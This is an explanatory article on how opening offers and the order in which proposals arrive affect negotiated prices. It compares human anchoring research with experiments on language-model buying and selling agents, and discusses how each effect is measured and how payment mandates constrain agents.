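# Anchoring and First-Offer Effects in Language-Model Negotiating Agents

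## What are anchoring on an opening offer and acceptance of a first proposal?

Anchoring is the tendency of later judgements to shift towards a number seen earlier. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1970s, and bargaining is one of the settings they study most, because a price negotiation nearly always begins with somebody naming a figure. People and firms have now begun to try out language-model agents as buyers and sellers, which raises the question of whether these agents show anchoring too. In such an agent, a large language model reads incoming messages, chooses the next step and carries it out through software, for instance by sending an offer or making a payment.

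Two patterns recur in tests of language-model negotiating agents. When two parties negotiate, the price they agree on moves with the opening offer, the first price or set of terms that either names. When several sellers compete in a simulated marketplace, a buyer's agent usually buys from the seller whose complete offer arrives first, without comparing later offers. Researchers have used "anchoring" for both patterns, but they are different behaviours, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

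### How an agent negotiates

An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. The principal's instructions and limits are the agent's mandate, which in most experiments is a few sentences in the prompt, the text given to the model before it writes anything. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used short prompts of this kind for bargaining over second-hand goods. The buyer's prompt contained the product, the price the buyer would like to pay, a personality to act out, and permission to pay more "if the item is really good or there are other perks". The seller's prompt contained the product, a description, a personality, the price the seller hoped for, and an instruction to bargain for a higher one.

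The two sides then take turns. The model reads its mandate and everything both sides have written so far, then produces one message. A surrounding program passes that message to the other agent, whose model does the same. An opening offer therefore stays in the text that each model reads at every later turn. Takenami and colleagues assigned every message one of five states: offer, pondering, acceptance, breakdown or chit-chat. Their negotiations ended at acceptance or breakdown, or after 20 turns.

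*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market with many sellers, where shopping agents order from restaurants or hire contractors. A shopping agent searches a catalogue of businesses and writes to as many of them as it likes. A business's agent can answer with ordinary text or with an order proposal, a structured offer that lists items, quantities and prices. The shopping agent accepts a proposal by sending a payment that names it. Proposals arrive one by one, and the shopping agent has to fetch its new messages to see them. Once it has one proposal, it must choose at each step between paying now and looking for more.

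An agent that accepts an offer commits its principal to the deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let agents trade their belongings in an office marketplace. A model interviewed each employee about what to buy and sell, at what prices and in what manner, and the answers became the agent's prompt. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without asking anyone for approval. The company ran four versions of the market at once and had promised to honour the deals from one of them, so the employees later met and handed over the goods. That promise made the deals binding, and Anthropic noted that legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf do not yet exist.

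### One sale, two effects

Suppose an agent is buying a used office chair. The seller hopes to get $100 for it, which is the seller's target price. A dealer has already offered the seller $70, so $70 is the seller's reservation price, the worst price at which a party should still agree. The buyer's target price is $75. The same chair costs $110 in a shop nearby, so the buyer's reservation price is $110.

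Any price in the bargaining zone, between $70 and $110, leaves both parties better off than no deal. At $88, the seller does $18 better than with the dealer and the buyer does $22 better than in the shop. At $96, the gains are $26 and $14. Each extra dollar in the price moves a dollar of gain from the buyer to the seller. The reservation prices determine whether there should be a deal but not where in the zone the price should fall, so an opening offer can affect the price.

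Suppose the seller opens at $100 and the two agents settle at $88. In a second run with the same chair and the same mandates, the seller opens at $120 and they settle at $96. No buyer should pay $120, since the shop is cheaper, and neither party's alternatives have changed. The anchoring effect is the extra $8 the buyer pays after the higher opening offer.

In a second case, the buyer has the same limit, but three sellers have the same chair in the same condition, and the agent has written to all of them. Proposals arrive for $95 after two seconds, $84 after five, and $90 after nine. The agent pays $95 as soon as the first proposal arrives. No seller has talked it into a higher price, and $95 is well below its limit, but it pays $11 more than the lowest proposal because it doesn't wait for the others. This is first-proposal acceptance, which means paying the first seller to send a proposal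 without comparing later ones. Bansal and colleagues call it first-proposal bias, and in places describe it as anchoring on the first proposal received.

Anchoring is the effect of the opening price on the price an agent agrees to, while first-proposal acceptance is about when the agent stops searching. A test of anchoring varies only the opening price, whereas a test of first-proposal acceptance varies only the order in which the same proposals arrive. An agent could easily show one effect without the other. One that waits for all three proposals and pays $84 might still be pulled towards a higher price by a single seller who opens at $120. Another might ignore the opening price when it haggles but never wait for a second seller.

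Anchoring and first-proposal acceptance can also overlap in one purchase. If the agent waits but judges the later proposals against the $95 it saw first, it is anchoring in a market with several sellers. A researcher can observe this only if agents read the later proposals before paying.

Arrival order is also distinct from the order of the search results. A restaurant listed third can reply first, so Bansal and colleagues tested list position and arrival order separately.

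### Three measures of the anchoring effect

The anchoring index is the change in the final price divided by the change in the opening offer that caused it. For the chair:

(96 − 88) ÷ (120 − 100) = 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4

The final price rose by 40 cents for each extra dollar in the opening offer, which is an anchoring index of 0.4. An index of 0 means that the opening offer had no effect on the final price, and 1 means that the final price rose as much as the opening offer did.

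The index measures how far the final price moves, but not why. A buyer's agent that always counters at $75 and then splits the difference would pay $87.50 after the $100 opening and $97.50 after the $120 opening. Its index would be 0.5, even though the higher opening never changed any estimate of the chair's value. The index also doesn't show whether the movement was a mistake, since a seller may open high because the chair is nearly new, and a sensible buyer would take that into account. If a $300 opening makes the buyer walk away, there is no final price to put into the formula, so an average over completed deals leaves out the runs in which the high opening lost the seller the deal.

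A single pair of negotiations proves little because a language model can write something different each time it runs. Researchers therefore repeat the sale many times and compare groups. The standardised difference, d, is the difference between two group means divided by their common standard deviation, which measures how widely individual prices scatter around their group's mean. If ten negotiations with the $100 opening average $88, ten with the $120 opening average $96, and the standard deviation in both groups is $10, then d = 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. Small samples make d slightly too large on average, so a corrected version, g, reduces it. With 20 negotiations in two groups, the usual correction factor is 1 − 3 ÷ (4 × 18 − 1), or about 0.96, which gives g = 0.77.

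The values of d and g do not show how much money changed hands. If the rise is still $8 but the standard deviation of the prices is only $2, d becomes 4. A model that gives almost the same answer on every run can thus produce a very large standardised difference from a modest rise in price. Two groups can therefore have the same anchoring index but very different values of d, which matters for any comparison with people, whose behaviour may vary more or less than repeated runs of one model.

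Correlation, written r, describes how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Take five sales of similar chairs:

| Opening offer | Final price |
|---|---|
| $90 | $84 |
| $100 | $90 |
| $110 | $88 |
| $120 | $96 |
| $130 | $97 |

The two columns have a correlation of r = 0.92, so a higher opening offer almost always goes with a higher final price. But r does not measure how much the final price changes. If every final price were half as far from the $91 average, r would still be 0.92, but the final price would rise by only about 16 cents per extra dollar of opening offer, instead of 32.

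A correlation between opening offers and final prices doesn't show that the offers influenced the prices. In a set of sales that ranges from lamps to sofas, expensive goods have high opening offers and high final prices, so the correlation would be strong even if every buyer ignored the opening offer. The correlation can be evidence of anchoring only when the experimenter varies the opening offer for the same goods.

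Correlation can hide an anchoring effect as well as exaggerate one. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, measures anchoring by the correlations between opening and final terms, and warns that pooling different types of buyer blurs these correlations. In an invented example, a supplier opens at 60 or 70 units without knowing whether the buyer is large or small. The large buyer ends up with 75 units after the lower opening and 79 after the higher one. The small buyer ends up with 45 and 49. For each buyer, ten more units in the opening offer add four to the contract. Yet across all four contracts, r is only 0.13, because the difference between the buyers is much larger than the effect of the opening.

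First-proposal acceptance needs a different measure, the share of purchases that go to the first proposal, because the outcome is a choice among sellers. If three sellers make equally good offers and the agent has no preference for early ones, each arrival position should get about a third of purchases. A share of 24 out of 30, or 80%, would be far above that. The share does not measure the cost to the principal, which is zero if the proposals are identical and $11 in the chair example. A record of the agent's steps is also needed to tell whether the agent read the other proposals and rejected them or never saw them.

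### What the mandate leaves open

A principal could write "ignore the seller's first price" or "collect three proposals before you pay", but few mandates include such instructions. The model must still produce a next message, so where the instructions don't determine it, habits from training do. These might include answering a high price the way buyers in its training text did, or finishing a task soon after finding an adequate answer. Experiments are needed to identify which habits a model has.

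The prompts that Takenami and colleagues used show how wide the gap can be. They contained target prices but no reservation prices, and the buyer's basic prompt contained no guidance on the seller's opening offer. The researchers added limits only afterwards, to score the results, by dividing the distance between the two targets in the proportions 3 : 4 : 3. In one apartment sale, the buyer's target was $1,530 and the seller's was $2,550, which put the seller's limit at $1,836 and the buyer's at $2,244. A buyer's agent that agreed to $2,300 would have overpaid by this standard, but its prompt did not include the $2,244 limit, and the model had to decide for itself whether the apartment was "really good".

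The shopping agents of Bansal and colleagues had firmer instructions. They were to find a business that met all the requirements at the lowest price, and they had the average price of the items they were shopping for. A single proposal can't show whether its price is the lowest, so the instructions implied some comparison. The agents had to work out for themselves how many proposals to compare and how long to wait for them.

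Principals outside the laboratory may give their agents less information. The interviews in Project Deal took under ten minutes and, as Anthropic acknowledged, did not always draw out much detail. One participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to the one the participant already had.

Payment systems are starting to formalize mandates. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google announced in September 2025, lets a user sign a set of conditions, after which the agent may complete any purchase that meets them without the user present. (AP2 uses "mandate" for the signed document.) The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines ten kinds of condition, which cover the permitted merchants, the permitted items, the payee, the means of payment, the firm that initiates the payment, the range of the amount, the total budget, repeat purchases, the date, and a link between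 the payment and the order. None covers how many proposals the agent should compare or how it should treat an opening price. A sample request in an earlier version of the format reads, in full, "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", and its fields for merchants and product codes are empty.

Developers can add new conditions to AP2 if they specify how to check them. A spending cap is easy to check against a finished order, but a rule such as "compare three proposals first" would be harder because the merchant checking the order has no record of rival sellers' offers.

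## How strongly do first offers move human negotiators?

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea of anchoring in 1974 and demonstrated it in an experiment that involved no bargaining. *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* (Orr and Guthrie, 2006) describes the experiment. Participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They then judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The group that saw 10 estimated 25%, and the group that saw 65 estimated 45%.

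The anchoring index for this experiment is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36, even though participants had no reason to treat the wheel as evidence about the United Nations.

The index comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. A calibration group first estimated a set of uncertain quantities with no anchor. The 15th and 85th percentiles of its answers became the low and high anchors. Other participants judged whether each quantity was above or below one of these anchors, then estimated it. *What have I just done?* recounts one question, about the length of the Mississippi River, with anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles. Setting anchors at fixed percentiles makes different questions comparable. With arbitrary anchors, the index can fall simply because the high one is so extreme that people partly discount it.

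Orr and Guthrie describe several other experiments in enough detail to calculate an index for each.

| Who judged what | Low and high number | Average answers | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance professionals: the most an insurer should pay to settle a claim | Policy limit of $150,000 or $500,000 | $51,111 and $79,352 | 0.08 |
| Auditors: frauds per 1,000 companies | 10 or 200 | 16.5 and 43.1 | 0.14 |
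| MBA students: the price they agreed for a used truck | Rival bid of $15,000 or $20,000 | $18,110 and $19,733 | 0.32 |
| German judges: a prison sentence | Prosecutor's demand of 2 or 34 months | About 19 and 30 months | 0.34 |
| Mock jurors: damages for a leg injury | Lawyer's request of $100,000 or $700,000 | $90,333 and $421,538 | 0.55 |

The index values range from 0.08 to 0.55, so no single figure can represent human anchoring. The anchors also differ in how much they should influence people. Only the students buying the truck bargained with anyone. They had received a tip about what another purchaser would pay the seller, so their index of 0.32 combines reasonable inference with any bias.

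*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of anchoring in general, finds an average standardised difference of g = 0.825 across 1,280 comparisons of high with low anchors. The difference remains large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. The effect is weaker, or absent, when the anchor is random or belongs to a different dimension from the judgement. Opening offers are seldom random. Orr and Guthrie note that the list price of a house often conveys something about its market value, but a buyer can rely on it too heavily.

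### Opening offers between two people

Negotiation researchers usually call the opening offer the "first offer". Their experiments mostly involve two parties, so they provide evidence about anchoring but not about first-proposal acceptance.

*First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments on simulated price negotiations, in which whichever side made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better price. First offers also strongly predicted the final price. *First offers in negotiations* (Oesch and Galinsky) reports that among experienced managers they explained over half of the variance in final prices, a correlation above 0.7. Some of that correlation may come from differences between negotiators, since a confident person might open high and also bargain hard afterwards.

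The advantage of making the first offer disappeared when the recipient focused on information inconsistent with that offer. In one experiment, recipients thought about the opponent's alternatives to a deal, and in another, about the opponent's reservation price. In the office chair example, the buyer would think about the dealer's $70 while the seller asks for $120.

Orr and Guthrie pooled simulated negotiations of this kind, nearly all face to face, and left out surveys that only asked people how they would respond. According to Townson's (2019) summary in *The Anchoring Effect*, the overall correlation between anchor and outcome was 0.49 across sixteen studies, so the anchor accounted for about a quarter of the variance in outcomes (0.49² ≈ 0.24). Some of the anchors were not opening offers, such as the tips that the experimenters gave the truck buyers.

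Orr and Guthrie expected anchors to have less influence on experienced negotiators and on people with good information about the goods, but found only some support for each idea. Townson combined 84 results from anchoring research in general and found an average correlation of 0.40, with a stronger effect among people with relevant expertise. Those results cover courtroom and estimation tasks as well as bargaining, so they don't show that experienced negotiators do worse than novices, but they give little reason to expect that experience protects them.

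Townson also criticises the correlation of 0.49 because it is based on only sixteen studies and because Orr and Guthrie did not adequately correct for flaws such as imprecise measurement, which tend to make a correlation look smaller than it is.

### The evidence from 90 studies

*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger meta-analysis, with 374 effects from 90 studies and 16,334 participants. It includes only offers made by a party to the negotiation, not random numbers or third-party estimates. Besides price, it covers impasses (negotiations that end without a deal) and subjective value (how people feel about the outcome, the process and the other party).

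| Comparison | Number of effects | Average effect | 80% credibility interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value obtained by the side that opens, against the side that replies | 80 | g = 0.42 | −0.32 to 1.16 |
| Correlation between the opening offer and the value agreed | 53 | r = 0.62 (g = 1.56) | g from 0.29 to 2.83 |
| Value obtained after an ambitious opening, against a moderate one | 187 | g = 1.14 | −0.12 to 2.40 |
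| Reaching a deal after an ambitious opening | 13 | g = −0.42 | −0.83 to −0.01 |
| Recipient's subjective value after an ambitious opening | 41 | g = −0.40 | −0.64 to −0.17 |

A negative sign means a worse result for the side that made the first offer. The credibility interval is the range that should contain the true effect in 80% of comparable studies. The intervals for prices are very wide, so the setting matters a great deal and the averages are poor guides to any one negotiation.

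The figures for value obtained measure different things. The advantage of 0.42 is for making the first offer, whatever the price. Some first offers are timid, and a seller may even ask for less than the buyer was about to offer. *When your anchor sinks your boat* presents experiments in which one party had complete background information, the other had none, and each did better when it did not make the first offer.

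The difference of 1.14 comes from experiments in which researchers set the opening offer and compare a high one with a lower one. These are the closest human counterpart to tests that vary the opening offer put to a language model. The size of the effect depends on the gap between the two openings. Petrowsky and colleagues estimate that each additional percentage point of difference adds 0.045 to g, so openings of $1,000 and $1,100 should produce an effect of about 0.45. By the same rule, an effect of 1.14 would correspond to a gap of about 25%. Doubling the gap should therefore produce a larger g even if the people tested are equally susceptible.

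The correlation of 0.62 comes from negotiations in which openings varied naturally. This setting is more realistic, but other differences between negotiators may contribute to the correlation, as with Galinsky and Mussweiler's managers.

Publication bias weakens the case for simply going first. Petrowsky and colleagues applied seven methods for detecting or correcting it. Four produced corrected estimates of the first-mover advantage, ranging from −0.13 to 0.32, and three of these were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evidence for ambitious openings is less affected. Two methods reduced the effect to 0.32 and 0.56, though the 0.56 estimate was too imprecise to exclude zero, and three methods detected no bias. None of the seven detected bias in the results on impasses, and only one detected it in the results on subjective value, reducing that effect slightly to −0.34.

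The effects on price are smaller in complex negotiations. Across all the measures of value obtained, the average g was 1.17 when the parties negotiated a single issue, 0.35 with two issues and 0.71 with three or more. The correlation between opening offer and outcome was 0.67 when the parties' interests were strictly opposed, and 0.42 when they could trade concessions on issues they valued differently or unknowingly wanted the same thing on some issue. Only three studies varied the size of the opening offer in these more complex settings, so the evidence there is limited.

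Of the 374 effects, 366 come from artificial negotiations: vignettes (written scenarios to which people respond), laboratory experiments and classroom exercises. Some vignettes ended with the participant's counteroffer, which the researchers used in place of a final price. This made no detectable difference to the averages. Western samples account for 77 of the 90 studies, and only six studies were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses in advance.

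### Selective accessibility and anger

An opening offer can affect what a recipient thinks about the goods. According to the theory of selective accessibility, people who see a number briefly consider whether it might be right, which brings to mind facts that would support it. For example, a buyer who sees a townhouse listed at $750,000 notices the large garden and oak floors. Those features then come to mind more easily, and a price near $750,000 seems more reasonable.

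Orr and Guthrie describe an experiment that supports this account over a simpler one, in which any number that comes to mind pulls the next estimate towards it. Participants judged whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres. Some then estimated its height and others its width. The anchor affected the height estimates much more strongly, as this account would predict if the anchor brought facts about tallness to mind. Under the simpler account, it should have affected both about equally.

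Another explanation is insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move away from it step by step, and stop at the first figure that seems plausible. The recipient may also react to the person making the offer. An extreme price can make that person look powerful or unpleasant, and it can make the recipient angry.

Petrowsky and colleagues tested these explanations together in two preregistered experiments in which participants in the United States played buyers. In one, 1,052 people negotiated the price of a pharmaceutical plant and were told to pay no more than $25 million. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. In the other, 1,069 people negotiated several issues in the purchase of a café.

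After reading the opening offer, the buyers estimated the chance of an impasse, rated the relationship, and then made a counteroffer. A scripted seller rejected anything below the opening price and asked for more, until the buyer either met that price or had made four counteroffers. Because the seller never conceded, these experiments measure how far buyers moved, using the final counteroffer in place of an agreed price.

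Higher openings produced higher counteroffers. For the plant, each $5 million increase in the opening raised the final counteroffer by about half a standard deviation. The opening explained 32% of the variance in final counteroffers for the plant and 18% for the café. In both experiments, higher openings also made buyers expect an impasse more and value the relationship less. The samples were large and the results followed preregistered predictions, so the evidence for the effect of ambitious openings doesn't come only from older studies.

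The buyers then answered questions about their thoughts and feelings. In their summary, Petrowsky and colleagues attribute counteroffers to selective accessibility, and impasses and poor relations to anger. The part about anger is well supported. Higher openings made buyers angrier, and angrier buyers thought a deal less likely and rated the relationship lower. One analysis divided the explained variance among the proposed causes. Anger accounted for 42% of the explained variance in the expected chance of a deal for the plant and 52% for the café, but only about 2% in final counteroffers. A high opening could therefore still pull an angry buyer towards a high price while making the buyer more willing to leave.

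The results for selective accessibility are harder to interpret. Buyers who reported thinking more about the plant's benefits made higher counteroffers, as the theory predicts, but higher openings led buyers to report thinking about those benefits less. If a high opening reduces favourable thoughts, those thoughts cannot explain why it raises the counteroffer. The same reversal appeared for insufficient adjustment, since buyers who faced higher openings were more inclined to say they had moved far enough from them.

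Petrowsky and colleagues suggest that anger at an extreme price may have kept buyers from dwelling on the good points of the purchase. They also suggest that buyers can feel they have adjusted a long way while remaining too close to the opening offer. A buyer who answers $36 million with $24 million has moved twice as far as one who answers $26 million with $20 million, but is still offering $4 million more. Questionnaires may also be a poor way to measure processes that are largely unconscious. The buyers completed them after their last counteroffer, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

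Of the factors expected to help the party who opens, only perceived power had the predicted effect. Buyers saw sellers who opened higher as more powerful, and buyers who saw the seller as more powerful offered more. Perceived power accounted for 44% of the explained variance in final counteroffers for the plant and 12% for the café. Part of the human response to a high opening may therefore be a judgement about the other party rather than an error caused by the number.

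### The negotiations that end without a deal

Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School argues that research on first offers exaggerates the benefit of ambitious ones. He points out that some studies excluded negotiations that ended in an impasse, and that participants in a simulation may want an agreement more than people in real negotiations do (Harvard Program on Negotiation, *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*).

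Leaving out impasses biases the average price upward when the opening is high. The buyers who walk away are likely to be those who would have paid least, so the average among the remaining buyers rises even if none of them agreed to pay more.

Petrowsky and colleagues answered the objection by analysing impasses as a separate outcome, and they found that impasses were more common after ambitious openings, as Bazerman expected. By a standard conversion, their g of −0.42 means that the odds of an impasse are about 2.1 times as high after an ambitious opening as after a moderate one. In the office-chair example, the seller gained $18 after opening at $100 and $26 after opening at $120. If 10% of negotiations failed after the lower opening, about 19% would fail after the higher one. Counting each failure as a gain of zero, the seller would average $16.20 with the lower opening and about $21 with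 the higher. The higher opening would still earn more, but its advantage would fall from $8 to less than $5. If it had raised the price by only $2, the additional failures would have cancelled the gain.

The reply is only partial, because the estimate for impasses comes from seven studies of single-issue negotiations, and the estimates for agreed prices still leave out failed negotiations. Petrowsky and colleagues recommend that future studies report results both with and without impasses. Bazerman's point about motivation also stands, because few of the studies observed real negotiations. If people outside the laboratory are more willing to walk away, ambitious first offers end more negotiations without a deal than the meta-analysis suggests.

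One-off experiments also can't show how a first offer affects later negotiations, and all but 17 of the 374 effects in the meta-analysis came from single encounters. *Winning a battle but losing the war* argues that an aggressive first offer may bring a gain now but a loss later, because the counterpart's resentment can damage the opener's reputation. For simple, one-time negotiations, Petrowsky and colleagues still recommend opening first and ambitiously. When the relationship matters or there are several issues to trade, they suggest considering a more modest first offer or letting the other side open.

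A harsh first offer can make a deal more likely if the opener then makes a large concession. Orr and Guthrie describe an experiment in which students played the buyer of a defective car and received a final settlement offer of $12,000. Those who had first heard an offer of $2,000 were more likely to accept than those who had first heard $10,000, because the final offer seemed generous by comparison. In the experiments of Petrowsky and colleagues, by contrast, the scripted seller never conceded anything.

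## Do language-model agents settle at worse prices when the other side opens high?

Researchers have tested anchoring in language-model agents since 2024, and in most tests buyers' agents paid more when the seller opened higher. It is harder to tell how much of the increase comes from the opening offer itself, because in most of these tests a second model plays the seller and chooses how to bargain after its opening offer. In the human experiments of Petrowsky and colleagues, a scripted seller followed the same rule whatever its opening price.

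### NegotiationArena

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, open-source software in which two language models play bargaining games. In its sales game, the seller has one object to sell for an invented currency, the ZUP. Only the seller is told the object's production cost, and only the buyer is told the buyer's maximum price. The seller always makes the first offer. Each model writes its reasoning in a private part of its message, and the game ends when one side accepts a price or after ten rounds.

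For the anchoring test, GPT-4 played both sides of 100 games. The seller's cost was drawn at random from between 20 and 40 ZUP and the buyer's limit from between 60 and 80, so every game had prices that both sides could accept. Higher opening offers tended to go with higher final prices, with a rank correlation of 0.72, a measure that compares the order of the values rather than their amounts.

Bianchi and colleagues concluded that the opening offer was a strong anchor. However, the seller's cost also varied from game to game, and a higher cost is a reason both to open higher and to hold out for a higher price. Some of the correlation between opening offers and final prices would therefore arise without any anchoring.

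Opening first did not give sellers an overall advantage. In separate games among four models, the seller's cost was always 40 ZUP and the buyer's limit was 60. Most pairs settled below the midpoint of 50, and GPT-4 paid about 41 on average as the buyer.

The buyer's own limit also affected its counteroffers. When Bianchi and colleagues raised that limit to about ten times the seller's cost, GPT-4's first counteroffer exceeded the seller's asking price in 41% of games, compared with 11% under an ordinary limit. Numbers in the text other than the opening offer can therefore also influence a model's reply.

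### Numeric and semantic anchoring in newer models

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, reran the games to test whether more capable models still show the effect. Their study covers six models and reports anchoring results for two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of the two played 100 games against itself, with costs and limits from the same ranges as in the original games.

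The first of the two patterns they describe, numeric anchoring, is the link between the opening offer and the final price. To compare games with different costs and limits, they rescaled both prices:

rescaled price = (price − seller's cost) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's cost)

The table gives the rank correlations between opening and final prices, both rescaled so that 0 is the seller's cost and 1 is the buyer's limit. The main experiments used a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words.

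| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The correlations are about as high as GPT-4's or higher, and Ríos and colleagues take them as evidence that better reasoning doesn't remove anchoring. The comparison with GPT-4 is rough, because Bianchi and colleagues correlated the prices themselves.

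The second pattern, semantic anchoring, affects how a seller chooses its opening price. The sellers' costs ranged from 20 to 40 ZUP, but their openings clustered at a few round numbers, especially 50 and other multiples of 5. Ríos and colleagues infer that the models don't calculate an opening from cost alone and tend to choose familiar numbers. This is a different sense of "anchoring", since nobody has yet made the seller an offer. It could still matter to a principal, because a seller that nearly always opens at 50 is easier for a counterpart to predict.

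The round-number openings also weaken the evidence for numeric anchoring. Suppose a seller opens at 50 and the buyer pays 45 in each of two games. In the first game, the seller's cost is 20 and the buyer's limit is 60, so the rescaled opening is 0.75 and the rescaled final price is 0.63. In the second, the cost is 40 and the limit is 80, so they are 0.25 and 0.13. Both rescaled prices are lower in the second game, although the actual prices are the same. Rescaling may therefore account for some of the correlation in the rerun, and for more of it if many openings were the same.

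The same paper contains games with a fixed cost of 40 and a fixed limit of 60, where this problem wouldn't arise, but it uses them to compare the models' profits. The rerun therefore shows that opening and final prices are still correlated in newer models, but not how much a buyer would save if the seller opened 10 ZUP lower.

### Bargaining over 161 second-hand items

Takenami and colleagues changed the seller's behaviour deliberately and kept the goods the same. They took 161 items, with descriptions and target prices for both sides, from CraigslistBargain, a dataset of bargaining dialogues. Agents negotiated over every item under three conditions:

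- In the baseline condition, neither prompt mentioned anchoring.
- In the high-opening condition, the seller's prompt explained the anchoring effect and instructed the seller to "make an initial offer higher than the target price".
- In the warned condition, the seller had the same instruction, and the buyer's prompt explained what the seller would do and suggested three ways to respond.

Takenami and colleagues put no figure in the high-opening prompt, so the size of the increase varied between negotiations. Xia and colleagues had set the opening at a fixed multiple of the target price in an earlier study of price negotiation, and Takenami and colleagues wanted results that didn't depend on one multiple.

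The agents negotiated over each item twice per condition, with new personalities each time, for a total of 322 negotiations. The researchers repeated the procedure with GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. In these runs, the same model played both buyer and seller.

They scored each side's result as a utility:

seller's utility = (price − seller's limit) ÷ (seller's target − seller's limit)

buyer's utility = (buyer's limit − price) ÷ (buyer's limit − buyer's target)

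Each side's utility is 1 at its target price, 0 at its limit, and negative beyond the limit. The limits lie at fixed points between the two targets, so the two utilities always add up to 4/7 (about 0.57), and any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other.

Take the apartment described earlier, with targets of $1,530 for the buyer and $2,550 for the seller, and limits of $2,244 and $1,836. In one baseline negotiation between two GPT-4o agents, the seller opened at $2,550 and they settled at $2,150:

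buyer's utility = (2,244 − 2,150) ÷ (2,244 − 1,530) = 94 ÷ 714 = 0.13

seller's utility = (2,150 − 1,836) ÷ (2,550 − 1,836) = 314 ÷ 714 = 0.44

In the high-opening condition, the seller opened at $2,750 and they settled at $2,450:

buyer's utility = (2,244 − 2,450) ÷ 714 = −206 ÷ 714 = −0.29

seller's utility = (2,450 − 1,836) ÷ 714 = 614 ÷ 714 = 0.86

The extra $300 moved 0.42 of utility from the buyer to the seller. The agents never saw the limits, so negative utility for the buyer doesn't mean the buyer broke an instruction. Takenami and colleagues allowed buyers to exceed their targets to keep negotiations from breaking down, so we can learn little from their results about how often a seller would lose the deal by opening high.

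The averages across all items point the same way:

| Model on both sides | Buyer's utility, baseline | High opening | High opening, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 |

All four models did worse as buyers when the seller was instructed to open high. In item-by-item significance tests, every difference between two conditions was significant at the 5% level.

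The utilities are easier to interpret as positions between the two targets. With GPT-4o, the average price rose from 73% to 99% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. With Llama 3, it rose from 41% to 85%. The instruction brought sellers close to their target price with every model. GPT-4o had the smallest fall in buyer's utility, but it was already paying the most in the baseline, so its sellers had less to gain before reaching their target.

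Individual results varied widely. GPT-4o's utility fell by 0.38 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so a high opening didn't lower the buyer's utility on every item. Part of the variation comes from the scoring. Each extra dollar lowers the buyer's utility by 0.71 for a stool with targets of $13 and $15, while the same drop for the apartment takes an extra $510. Cheap goods with close targets therefore have a large influence on the averages if their prices land even a few dollars from the targets.

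Warning the buyer about the tactic removed only part of the loss: about 16% for GPT-4o, 24% for GPT-4, 30% for Llama 3 and half for Qwen2.5. The prompt also advised the buyer to keep its own target price in mind, answer a very high opening with a low counteroffer, and ask the seller to justify the price. The experiment can't separate the effect of this advice from the effect of knowing about the tactic.

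### Do reasoning models anchor less?

Takenami and colleagues then replaced the buyer with a reasoning model and kept the same seller. OpenAI's o1 faced GPT-4o as the seller, and QwQ, which is based on Qwen2.5, faced Qwen2.5. They concluded that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. The table gives each buyer's utility in the baseline and how far it fell in the other two conditions.

| Buyer | Baseline utility | Fall after a high opening | Fall when warned |
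|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

(The paper's two tables give slightly different baseline figures for Qwen2.5.)

Without a warning, only QwQ's result supports the conclusion that long reasoning helps models resist a high opening. Its utility fell by 0.26, compared with 0.41 for Qwen2.5, while a high opening reduced o1's utility as much as GPT-4o's. With the warning, both reasoning models lost significantly less utility than the ordinary models, and QwQ did as well on average as it had in the baseline. The result for o1 suggests that long reasoning may help mainly when the prompt identifies the tactic and lists ways to counter it.

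In the warned condition, the seller of the same apartment opened at $2,850 against both GPT-4o and o1. GPT-4o agreed to $2,400, for a utility of −0.22. o1 first asked what made the apartment worth that much, then raised its offers slowly and agreed to $1,950, for a utility of 0.41. Takenami and colleagues examined 50 pairs of warned negotiations in which the seller's opening was the same, and o1 got the lower price in 35.

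A buyer can get better prices without being less sensitive to the opening offer. As a buyer, o1 scored 0.25 higher than GPT-4o in the baseline and 0.22 higher after a high opening. A principal would pay less with o1 in either case, but a seller would gain about as much from opening high against o1 as against GPT-4o.

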